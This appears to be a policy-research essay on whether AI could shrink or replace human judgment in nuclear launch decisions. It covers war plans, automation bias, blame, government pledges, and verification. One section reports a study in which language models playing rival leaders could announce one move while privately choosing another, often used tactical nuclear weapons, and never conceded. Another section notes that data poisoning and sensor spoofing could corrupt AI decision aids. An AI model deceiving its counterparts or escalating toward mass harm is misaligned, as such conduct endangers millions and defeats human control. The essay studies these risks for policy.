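Kahn thought the United States and the Soviet Union would never build a doomsday machine, mainly because both were fairly satisfied with what they had and would not run excessive risks to get more. His argument is weaker for a state that wants to change borders, like Russia in the Estonian scenario, or for a system that would launch one weapon instead of ending human life. Schwartz and Horowitz urge NATO countries not to copy such a system if Russia builds one. They recommend using war games to plan a response,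 which would depend on how believable the threat was and how much NATO valued the territory.

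## How military organisations can leave leaders with only a formal decision

Leaders can lose most of their control over a launch decision without choosing to give it up. Officers judge which warnings are serious, planners write the options, and the procedure leaves only a few minutes to choose. The head of government may be left to say only yes or no. Software that interprets warnings or ranks options could reduce the leader's role further, even in a country whose leaders would never agree to automate a launch.

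### Why commanders lean towards "always"

Much of the pressure comes from Peter Feaver's "always/never" dilemma, the demands that nuclear weapons always fire on a proper order and never otherwise. Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that measures to meet one demand can make it harder to meet the other. Permissive action links, for instance, stop a thief from arming a weapon, but they also stop a loyal crew that never receives the code. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones.

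Officers have to meet all three demands, but those in a force that exists to retaliate will probably worry most about failing to fire. Feaver and Geers suggest that officers may want to use nuclear weapons to protect their forces or territory, while civilians may prefer to accept some military losses to keep a war from growing. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, even though that decision belonged to President Eisenhower.

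Pre-delegation suits a commander with this worry. Communications that could survive every kind of attack would be extremely expensive and might be impossible to build, whereas Feaver and Geers describe authority given in advance as "essentially free". But it also increases the risk of an unauthorised launch. A commander who may have to act alone needs everything required to give a valid order, so nobody further down the chain could tell a forbidden order from a permitted one.

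Automating the launch decision would also remove the need for a working link to the president, but it would take the decision away from officers as well as civilians. In the Soviet Union, senior officers rejected the fully automatic trigger that the arms industry wanted. Commanders who care most about "always" therefore have more reason to automate the steps around the decision than the decision itself. These steps include detecting an attack, preparing a response and sending the order. As they get faster, the leader becomes the slowest part of the process, and officers have more reason to want a quick answer.

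Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that the United States should put more emphasis on keeping control of its nuclear weapons and avoiding accidents and unwise use as it modernises its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

### A war plan with 14 options and little choice

War plans limited presidents' choices long before any computer advised them. In September 1961 General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Kennedy on the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62). His text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), explains how planners narrowed more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations and grouped those around 1,060 aiming points.

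The plan's 14 options differed in how long American forces had to prepare, not in what the attack was meant to achieve. Option 1 used the 1,004 bombers and missiles already on alert, which carried 1,685 weapons. Option 14 assumed at least 14 hours of preparation and used 2,244 bombers and missiles with 3,267 weapons. The Joint Chiefs estimated that the alert force alone would have killed about 80 million people in the Soviet Union, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

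Kennedy could also hold back some attacks. The plan allowed him to spare most targets in Eastern Europe, and Lemnitzer accepted that a president could rule out direct attacks on cities. But he warned that carrying out only part of the plan involved "grave risks". The first bombers were supposed to destroy air defences so that later ones could get through, and removing some targets could therefore endanger the rest of the attack. Once the order had gone out, there was no effective way to rework the plan quickly. He concluded that "basically, the SIOP is designed for execution as a whole".

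Lemnitzer also argued against adding many more options, because they could cause confusion after a Soviet attack and make success less certain. His argument reflected the "always" demand. A simple plan is more likely to work despite damaged communications and frightened crews, but it gives the president fewer choices.

The historian David Rosenberg called SIOP-62 "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the rigid German war plan of 1914. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) shows that presidents disliked what their planners produced but struggled to change it. In 1958 Eisenhower was briefed on a study of a war in which the United States dropped a weapon on every Soviet city with more than 25,000 people. He objected to "100 per cent pulverization" and asked for the targets whose loss would paralyse the country most efficiently. He said the first report he received on SIOP-62 frightened "the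 devil out of me". Yet he had approved the plan's mix of military and urban targets, and he supported the finished version.

Robert McNamara had no more success as defence secretary. The plan appalled him, but the first revision under him, SIOP-63, was still massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). One insider described its options as "five choices for massive retaliation". Burr finds that the plan's basic structure lasted until the late 1970s, after the Nixon and Carter administrations had pressed for smaller options.

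Presidents now have more nuclear options than they once did. According to a letter in Inference, modern plans let leaders respond in kind or escalate, and choose whether to target military forces, command centres or war industries. But a president with only minutes to decide has to pick from a short list, and whoever wrote the list has already made most of the choices. If software helped to write or rank the list, some of those choices would depend on the software's data and the priorities its designers set.

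### Where AI is entering nuclear command

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan lists as managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. AI could help with each without changing the president's authority. General Anthony Cotton of Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

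Warning is probably the most important case. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine data from satellites, radar and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude.

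Intelligence software may shape a leader's view before any missile is launched. Rhombus Power, an American company, has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making", according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. The company also reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. A success rate across thousands of ordinary events is very weak evidence of how well the product would predict a nuclear attack.

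For planning and maintenance, the public evidence is mostly about what AI could do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) suggests that it could find the best flight path for a cruise missile, or predict when a part will fail so that crews can replace it in time. The use of AI in cybersecurity is further along. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that work on using AI to protect NC3 networks was continuing, although nuclear uses overall were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

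Conventional forces are moving much faster, and their intelligence also reaches the people who advise on nuclear weapons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in the American army, using a targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Similar staff cuts in nuclear warning would remove many of the people who might notice that something looked wrong.

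Much less is known about other countries. Kahn and colleagues mention that China and Russia are experimenting with AI decision aids for conventional war in their command structures. According to Lin, no state's specific uses of AI in nuclear command are publicly known. Shanahan says that in some other nuclear-armed states the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even more blurred than in the United States. AI that their armies bought for conventional war could therefore influence a nuclear decision without anyone planning it.

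### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias would matter most if people followed a machine's advice even when they could have seen that it was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, responded to advice in a military task. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. Some adviser descriptions mentioned extensive testing, and others said testing was still going on.

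People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they did so for an AI depended on how much they knew about the technology, as measured by their knowledge, familiarity and experience:

| Background in AI | Estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Many heads of government probably belong in the middle group. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures do not measure automation bias directly.

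Kahn and colleagues looked separately at how people responded to correct and incorrect AI advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated young civilians from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed incorrect advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians.

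Military training may explain the difference, though the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They paid more attention than the civilians to whether the adviser had been extensively tested. However, both groups often kept their own answer when the AI was right. Some may have distrusted the AI, and others may have been confident in their first answer.

People can die when operators trust a computer too much or too little. In 2003, an American Patriot missile system was involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because its operators normally relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the computer aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down.

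A president might be more likely than the cadets to accept bad advice. The cadets could look at the aircraft, whereas a president would see a summary of satellite and radar data and have no independent way to check it. A system's good record could make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A president would find it very hard to doubt a warning system that had been right for 20 years.

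The experiments also tested individuals, but a president depends on an organisation. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could require staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Every officer could then be properly sceptical in private and still pass its recommendation up the chain of command.

### Who takes the blame for a system they barely control

A leader who follows a system's bad recommendation may hope to blame the system, but could instead take the blame as the nearest human. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", which works like a car's crumple zone except that it protects the technology's reputation instead of the driver.

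One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly. The operators inferred from another tank that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Few readers would have learned that managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks, or that the control room made the problem hard to see.

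Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.

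The rule that only the president can order a nuclear launch might work in the same way. The president would be the human who gave the final approval, so the public could blame the president and largely excuse the software, its builders and the officers who chose it. Or the president might pass the blame down to the duty officer who had confirmed the warning.

Elish does not think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a fault the technicians had no way of knowing about. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of the accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a highly publicised disaster, before anyone has worked out what went wrong. A mistaken nuclear launch would fit that description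 better than almost any other event.

By contrast, in drone experiments by Zwald and colleagues, people blamed operators less as the weapon became more autonomous. Blaming a president is also fairer than blaming Elish's operators, such as the Air France pilots, who did not choose their sensors. A president can ask how a warning system works, order tests and refuse to rely on it.

### Keeping the decision and following the recommendation

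Lin imagines a system that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader, with no people involved in between. This would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the leader could judge the recommendation only by information from the same system.

Such a leader could approve the launch and later say that the best available system had advised it. The leader's role could shrink this far without anyone planning it. Each office might adopt a useful tool, cut the staff the tool replaced and shorten its briefing, until the leader had only a recommendation and a deadline. The table compares this arrangement with full automation, using the illustrative times and the small experiments from earlier sections.

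| | Leader routinely approves the recommendation | Full automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blame after a mistake | The leader can cite the advice but gave the order. Following advice reduced blame or punishment by about 20% in one experiment and not at all in another | The leader did not order that launch but chose the system. Delegating to a die reduced punishment by 36%, though the public may resent the abdication |
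| Speed | Fast enough for a missile that flies for about 11 minutes or more, if the leader takes one minute | Fast enough for a missile that flies for about four minutes or more |
| Control | The leader can refuse, but has little information on which to do so | The leader controls the design and the switch, and perhaps an override |
| If the leader is dead | A successor or an officer must decide | The system can still launch |

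For most attacks, routine approval is nearly as fast as full automation. It also does the leader much less political damage, because the leader gives up no legal power and there is no obvious abdication to criticise. Full automation has a clear advantage only against the fastest attacks or after decapitation.

The human check could still prevent very few mistaken launches. A leader might follow 19 out of 20 mistaken recommendations to launch. But I think the right to refuse matters, because a leader may have information that the system lacks. For example, a leader who was on a friendly telephone call with the supposed attacker would have an excellent reason to wait.

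### How a decision aid could give leaders more choice

Software could also make the leader's decision less of a formality. Agahi describes systems that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or spot odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Officers could then dismiss more false alarms before alerting the president. Rhombus says it once helped to calm an Indian-Pakistani confrontation, after it noticed that what was happening at some of Pakistan's bases might wrongly look like the run-up to a nuclear war.

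Faster analysis can also save time, as in the earlier example of a submarine attack. Whether the president gets those extra minutes depends on the armed forces, which could use them for a longer discussion or aim to launch sooner. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposes relaxing the deadline itself by adding a delayed response to the president's options (*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, 2019).

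An aid can catch only errors that show up in its data. Lin thinks an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the American training exercise of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything the sensors would report in a war. The officers on duty could go outside the system that had gone wrong and check with the sensor sites.

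Leaders therefore need to know what a recommendation is based on, and to have someone who can check it by other means. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls for regular independent reviews of how AI affects the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. Such reviews would also have to cover whether any of the officers working with the software still have the time, evidence and standing to tell a president that it is wrong.

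## What keeps leaders from automating launch

There is no public evidence that any state has automated the launch decision, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is ever likely to. In its account, leaders want to make the decision themselves, and voters would punish anyone who proposed giving it up. The technology is also unreliable, laws and international promises stand in the way, and armed forces have little use for AI in a nuclear war. Most of these reasons apply best to a leader who is alive, reachable and under public scrutiny. The arrangements that came closest to automation were secret and meant mainly for situations where the leader was dead or out of contact.

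### The wish to keep control

According to AI Frontiers, political leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgment, so a president who would not let a computer choose a Supreme Court justice would be unlikely to let one start a nuclear war. Consistent with this view, Truman insisted that the decision to bomb Japan had been his.

But Eisenhower, a confident former general, kept the launch decision only for as long as he could make it, and authorised commanders to retaliate if they could not reach him. The earlier condition for delegating was H − sM > A + C, where C is the value a leader places on keeping control. C is close to zero for decisions that would arise only after the leader's death. The wish for control therefore gives leaders a strong reason not to automate ordinary launch decisions, but little reason to reject a system that takes over after decapitation.

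According to AI Frontiers, autocrats would probably be even less willing to delegate. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, can order a nuclear launch. Control of nuclear weapons can also give a ruler power at home, because rivals may hesitate to remove him if only he can order a launch. A system that worked without him would make him easier to replace, and the engineers who maintained it would gain some power over him because they could alter it.

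Other researchers expect autocrats to automate more. In Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021), Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt cite James Johnson, who suggests that autocracies with centralised command and vulnerable weapons tend to automate in riskier ways and worry less about the ethics. Horowitz's point that autocrats distrust their officers supports this.

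Both views could be right if an autocrat automated only the steps that follow his own decision. A ruler who feared disobedience could have machines instead of crews carry out his launch order. He would still decide whether to launch, so this would not be full automation, but nobody could refuse a reckless order.

Some evidence suggests that China's armed forces are not seeking AI for launch decisions. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI project requests published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. However, a government would be unlikely to advertise a secret launch system. The Soviet Union did not even tell its own chief arms negotiator about Perimeter.

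The claim that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear war is based on their targets, which are mostly large and chosen in advance. In conventional war, AI helps them find and track thousands of moving targets. But the case for automating a launch is that leaders may have too little time to decide, and AI Frontiers itself warns that hypersonic weapons could cut that time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

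American nuclear forces are also adopting AI for analysis. Their commander, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "integral" to Strategic Command's mission, as Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Correll was talking about using AI to interpret data, not to launch missiles.

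### Software that enemies could deceive

A launch system would have to be adversarially robust, meaning that an enemy could not change its decisions by manipulating the information it receives. Engineers have found this very hard, according to AI Frontiers. An enemy might send false signals to the sensors, break into the network, or corrupt the data used to train a model. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that corrupted data could skew a decision aid's output, and that the opacity of such systems could let the error lead to a dangerous decision.

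Defending against deception is harder because different enemies would want the machine to make different mistakes. A country planning a first strike would want it to miss the attack. A terrorist group might want it to detect an attack that was not happening. If designers made the machine require more evidence before launching, it would be harder to trigger falsely, but a real attack would be easier to hide from it.

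Another weakness is the lack of training data. Su and colleagues note that there have been too few nuclear crises to help much. Better models might learn from fewer examples, but nobody could test a model's judgment against a real nuclear attack, so a leader would have to trust results from simulations.

These objections to machine learning apply mainly to a system that would launch on warning. They matter less for a simple rule that launches only after detecting nuclear explosions, because such a rule needs no training data and an enemy would find it hard to fake the flash, shock and radiation of explosions at several sites. The rule could still have faults like those in the Furtherance instructions.

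### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines how language models make nuclear decisions in a game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a threatened alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a regime fighting for survival. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could last up to 40 turns.

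In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war, described in words without any ranking. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

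The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

News reports and commentators often misstated these results. AI Frontiers wrote that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but 95% was the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling. Signalling includes alerts and posturing, in which nobody fires a weapon. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) correctly uses "signalling" in its title.

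Full nuclear war was rare. The percentages in the table's last row represent one case for Gemini, which chose war deliberately, and two for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into full war. But the models often used tactical weapons, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

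The effect of deadlines is probably the most important result for anyone designing a launch system. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a model that seemed cautious throughout its tests might behave very differently in a real attack, with only minutes to decide.

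No people played these games, so the results cannot show whether human leaders would have been more careful. But Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that the King's simulations reveal little about how a real crisis would escalate, because their scenarios are abstract.

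An automated launch system would also probably decide whether an attack had met the conditions for retaliation, rather than bargain with an enemy over many turns as the models in the simulations did. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists, and the simulations are better evidence about that use.

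### What the public and officials think

AI Frontiers predicts that a democratic leader who proposed automating nuclear launches would soon lose office. It cites a finding that only 3% of Americans would trust information from AI "almost all of the time", but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a particular weapon. Experiments on autonomous drones are more relevant, although the drones are not nuclear.

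*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a June 2022 survey of 999 Americans by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka. Participants read about a commander in Nigeria who wanted to attack a suspected insurgent camp. The commander could use a drone whose pilot chose the target or an autonomous drone that chose its own. When the description gave no information about mistakes, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone.

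Opposition weakened when participants learned how often the drones mistook civilians for insurgents. Compared with giving no information, telling participants that the error rates were equal doubled the odds that they would prefer the autonomous drone. Telling them that the autonomous drone made slightly fewer mistakes raised those odds about another tenfold. A much larger advantage in accuracy added little, so some people seem to object to the weapon for reasons other than accuracy.

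Telling participants that military officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly change their preference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility. These beliefs did not predict whether people supported the drone, which might encourage a leader who hopes to avoid blame by delegating to a machine.

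Public opposition might fade if a government could show that an automated launch system made fewer mistakes than people. It would struggle to show this without a record of real attacks. The public may also hold nuclear weapons to a stricter standard than drones.

In a later experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about errors. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries, so Chinese leaders may face less public resistance. They also don't face competitive elections.

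Public opinion can restrain a leader only if people know about the system. Eisenhower's instructions stayed mostly secret for almost 40 years.

Senior officials also seem to oppose automation. Onderco and Zutt interviewed top-level policymakers, who clearly expected that humans would always make launch decisions. Officials have good reason to give that answer whatever they think privately, but it matches governments' public promises. Onderco and Zutt add that people who hold such views can trust human judgment too much, since some leaders take more risks than others.

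### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons or their use. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea. The table gives the key words of seven pledges, with an assessment of whether a leader could switch on a fully automatic system in a crisis and still claim to have kept the promise.

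| Pledge | Key words | Could the leader claim to comply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | No |
| Joe Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes, by calling the switch the decision |
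| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | The use of AI must not weaken the rule that people take "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Probably not |
| China, November 2025 white paper | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility", with relevant weapons "under human control" | Yes, by accepting responsibility and keeping an override |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes, by calling the switch the decision |
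| Russia, 2026 report | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Yes, since a person judged when to switch it on |
| United States, May 2026 report | "in all cases", a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | No |

The United States, Britain and France made their 2022 pledge in a working paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). The Russian and American reports were for the next review conference, in 2026. The 2022 wording is the most demanding because it covers the information a leader receives and the steps that carry out an order, as well as the decision itself. No person would take part in those steps once a fully automatic system was on.

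Biden and Xi promised less, because their statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and a leader could say that a human had made that decision by switching on an automated launch system. The statement most naturally means that a person should decide after an attack begins, but the wording does not specify this. AI Frontiers describes it as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, which is clearer than what the two leaders affirmed.

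Section 1638 has a different gap, because it seems to assume that the president has already decided. It requires human action "in execution of decisions by the President", so it would most clearly rule out a machine that carried out a president's order without crews. A lawyer might argue that it does not cover a launch after the president's death, though that reading would go against its evident purpose.

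China's white paper emphasises responsibility, but a leader can take responsibility for a machine's decision without having any chance to change it. The paper also refers to "relevant weapons systems" in general, not specifically to nuclear launches.

Russia's wording is consistent with almost any account of Perimeter, including one in which sensors launch the command rockets after a leader has switched the system on. Russia also promises strict oversight by its top military and political leaders, but does not say they must approve each launch. In 2024 it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it clearly. Pakistan has endorsed "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged all nuclear-armed states to do the same.

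In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 version of the promise adds "in all cases" but drops the reference to all critical actions, so one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it, even if software handled most of the steps.

None of the seven pledges clearly forbids pre-delegation, because an officer is also a human. They also don't forbid a decision aid whose recommendations the leader almost always follows. Governments can therefore still shift some of the judgment away from the leader without removing people altogether.

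### Votes at the United Nations

In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They also urged nuclear-armed states to adopt policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This wording would make an automatic system harder to justify, but a leader could still argue that a machine switched on by a person does not act "autonomously".

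The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not.

A country could vote against the resolution without supporting automated launches. Britain, France and the United States had already made their own demanding promise, which the resolution mentions. They may have objected to its goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, or to its request that they report on their policies.

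The United States did explain its vote against a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5. It objected to "creating a global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), though it had supported a similar text in 2024. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against the broader resolution, but Britain and France did not.

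Governments have continued to discuss automating nuclear launch in 2026 but have not agreed on binding rules. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that an Indian delegate told the UN in October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records wide support for action on autonomous weapons in general. But a November conference on those weapons ended with a promise of more talks within two years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

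On 4 December 2026, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend the UN conference (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

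### Whether anyone could check

Even a government that clearly promised not to automate launch would have trouble proving that it was keeping its promise. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a computer has permission to launch the missiles. Inspecting the software would not provide proof either, for the same reasons that a leader would struggle to prove that a machine was in control.

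Governments have not agreed on what inspectors should look for when checking for human control. Su and colleagues note that some states may take "human control" to mean that a person approves each action, while others may think it is enough for a person to be able to intervene. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

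Kimball proposes physically separating AI that helps with early warning from the systems that can launch weapons. Inspectors could confirm that no cable connects the two more easily than they could interpret a large model, though somebody could connect one later. He wants states to report regularly to a group of experts on how they use AI in NC3, and in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) he also proposes independent audits. Audits by a country's own inspectors would reveal fewer secrets to its enemies, but would also do less to reassure them.

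Foreign intelligence agencies might notice signs of automated launch without access to the software, for example if a state removed its launch crews, stopped training them or changed its exercises. A system that stayed off until a crisis would be harder to detect, because the crews could keep doing their jobs until then.

### How a pledge raises the blame for delegating

A public promise not to automate the launch decision may restrain a leader even if nobody can verify it. Breaking the promise would increase A, the blame for abdication in the condition for delegating, because the leader would have broken their word as well as given up a duty. It would probably also increase s, the share of the machine's blame that reaches the leader, because it would be harder to present the machine's mistake as somebody else's fault.

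In the earlier illustration, H and M were 100 and s was 40%, so delegating reduced blame by 60. That was more than A + C, which came to 20 + 30 = 50. If a public promise doubled A to 40, A + C would be 70, and the leader would keep the decision.

Secrecy weakens this effect. If d is the chance that the public discovers the system, the leader expects blame of only 40d for abdication. Keeping the decision is better only if 40d + 30 > 60, which means d must be above 75%. If the promise also raised s to 60%, delegating would reduce blame by only 40, and keeping the decision would be better if d were above 25%. A promise can also make discovery more likely, because it gives an engineer or officer who objects to the system a reason to reveal it.

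In 1964, Lyndon Johnson said publicly that he alone controlled nuclear weapons. This made the secret instructions to commanders a greater political risk for him, but he neither corrected the statement nor cancelled the instructions.

The effect of a pledge also depends on why a leader wants to automate. A leader who wanted a faster response, or retaliation after a decapitation strike, could hide the system and hope nobody found out. A leader who wanted to make a threat more believable would have to tell the enemy about the system, and so would break the pledge openly.
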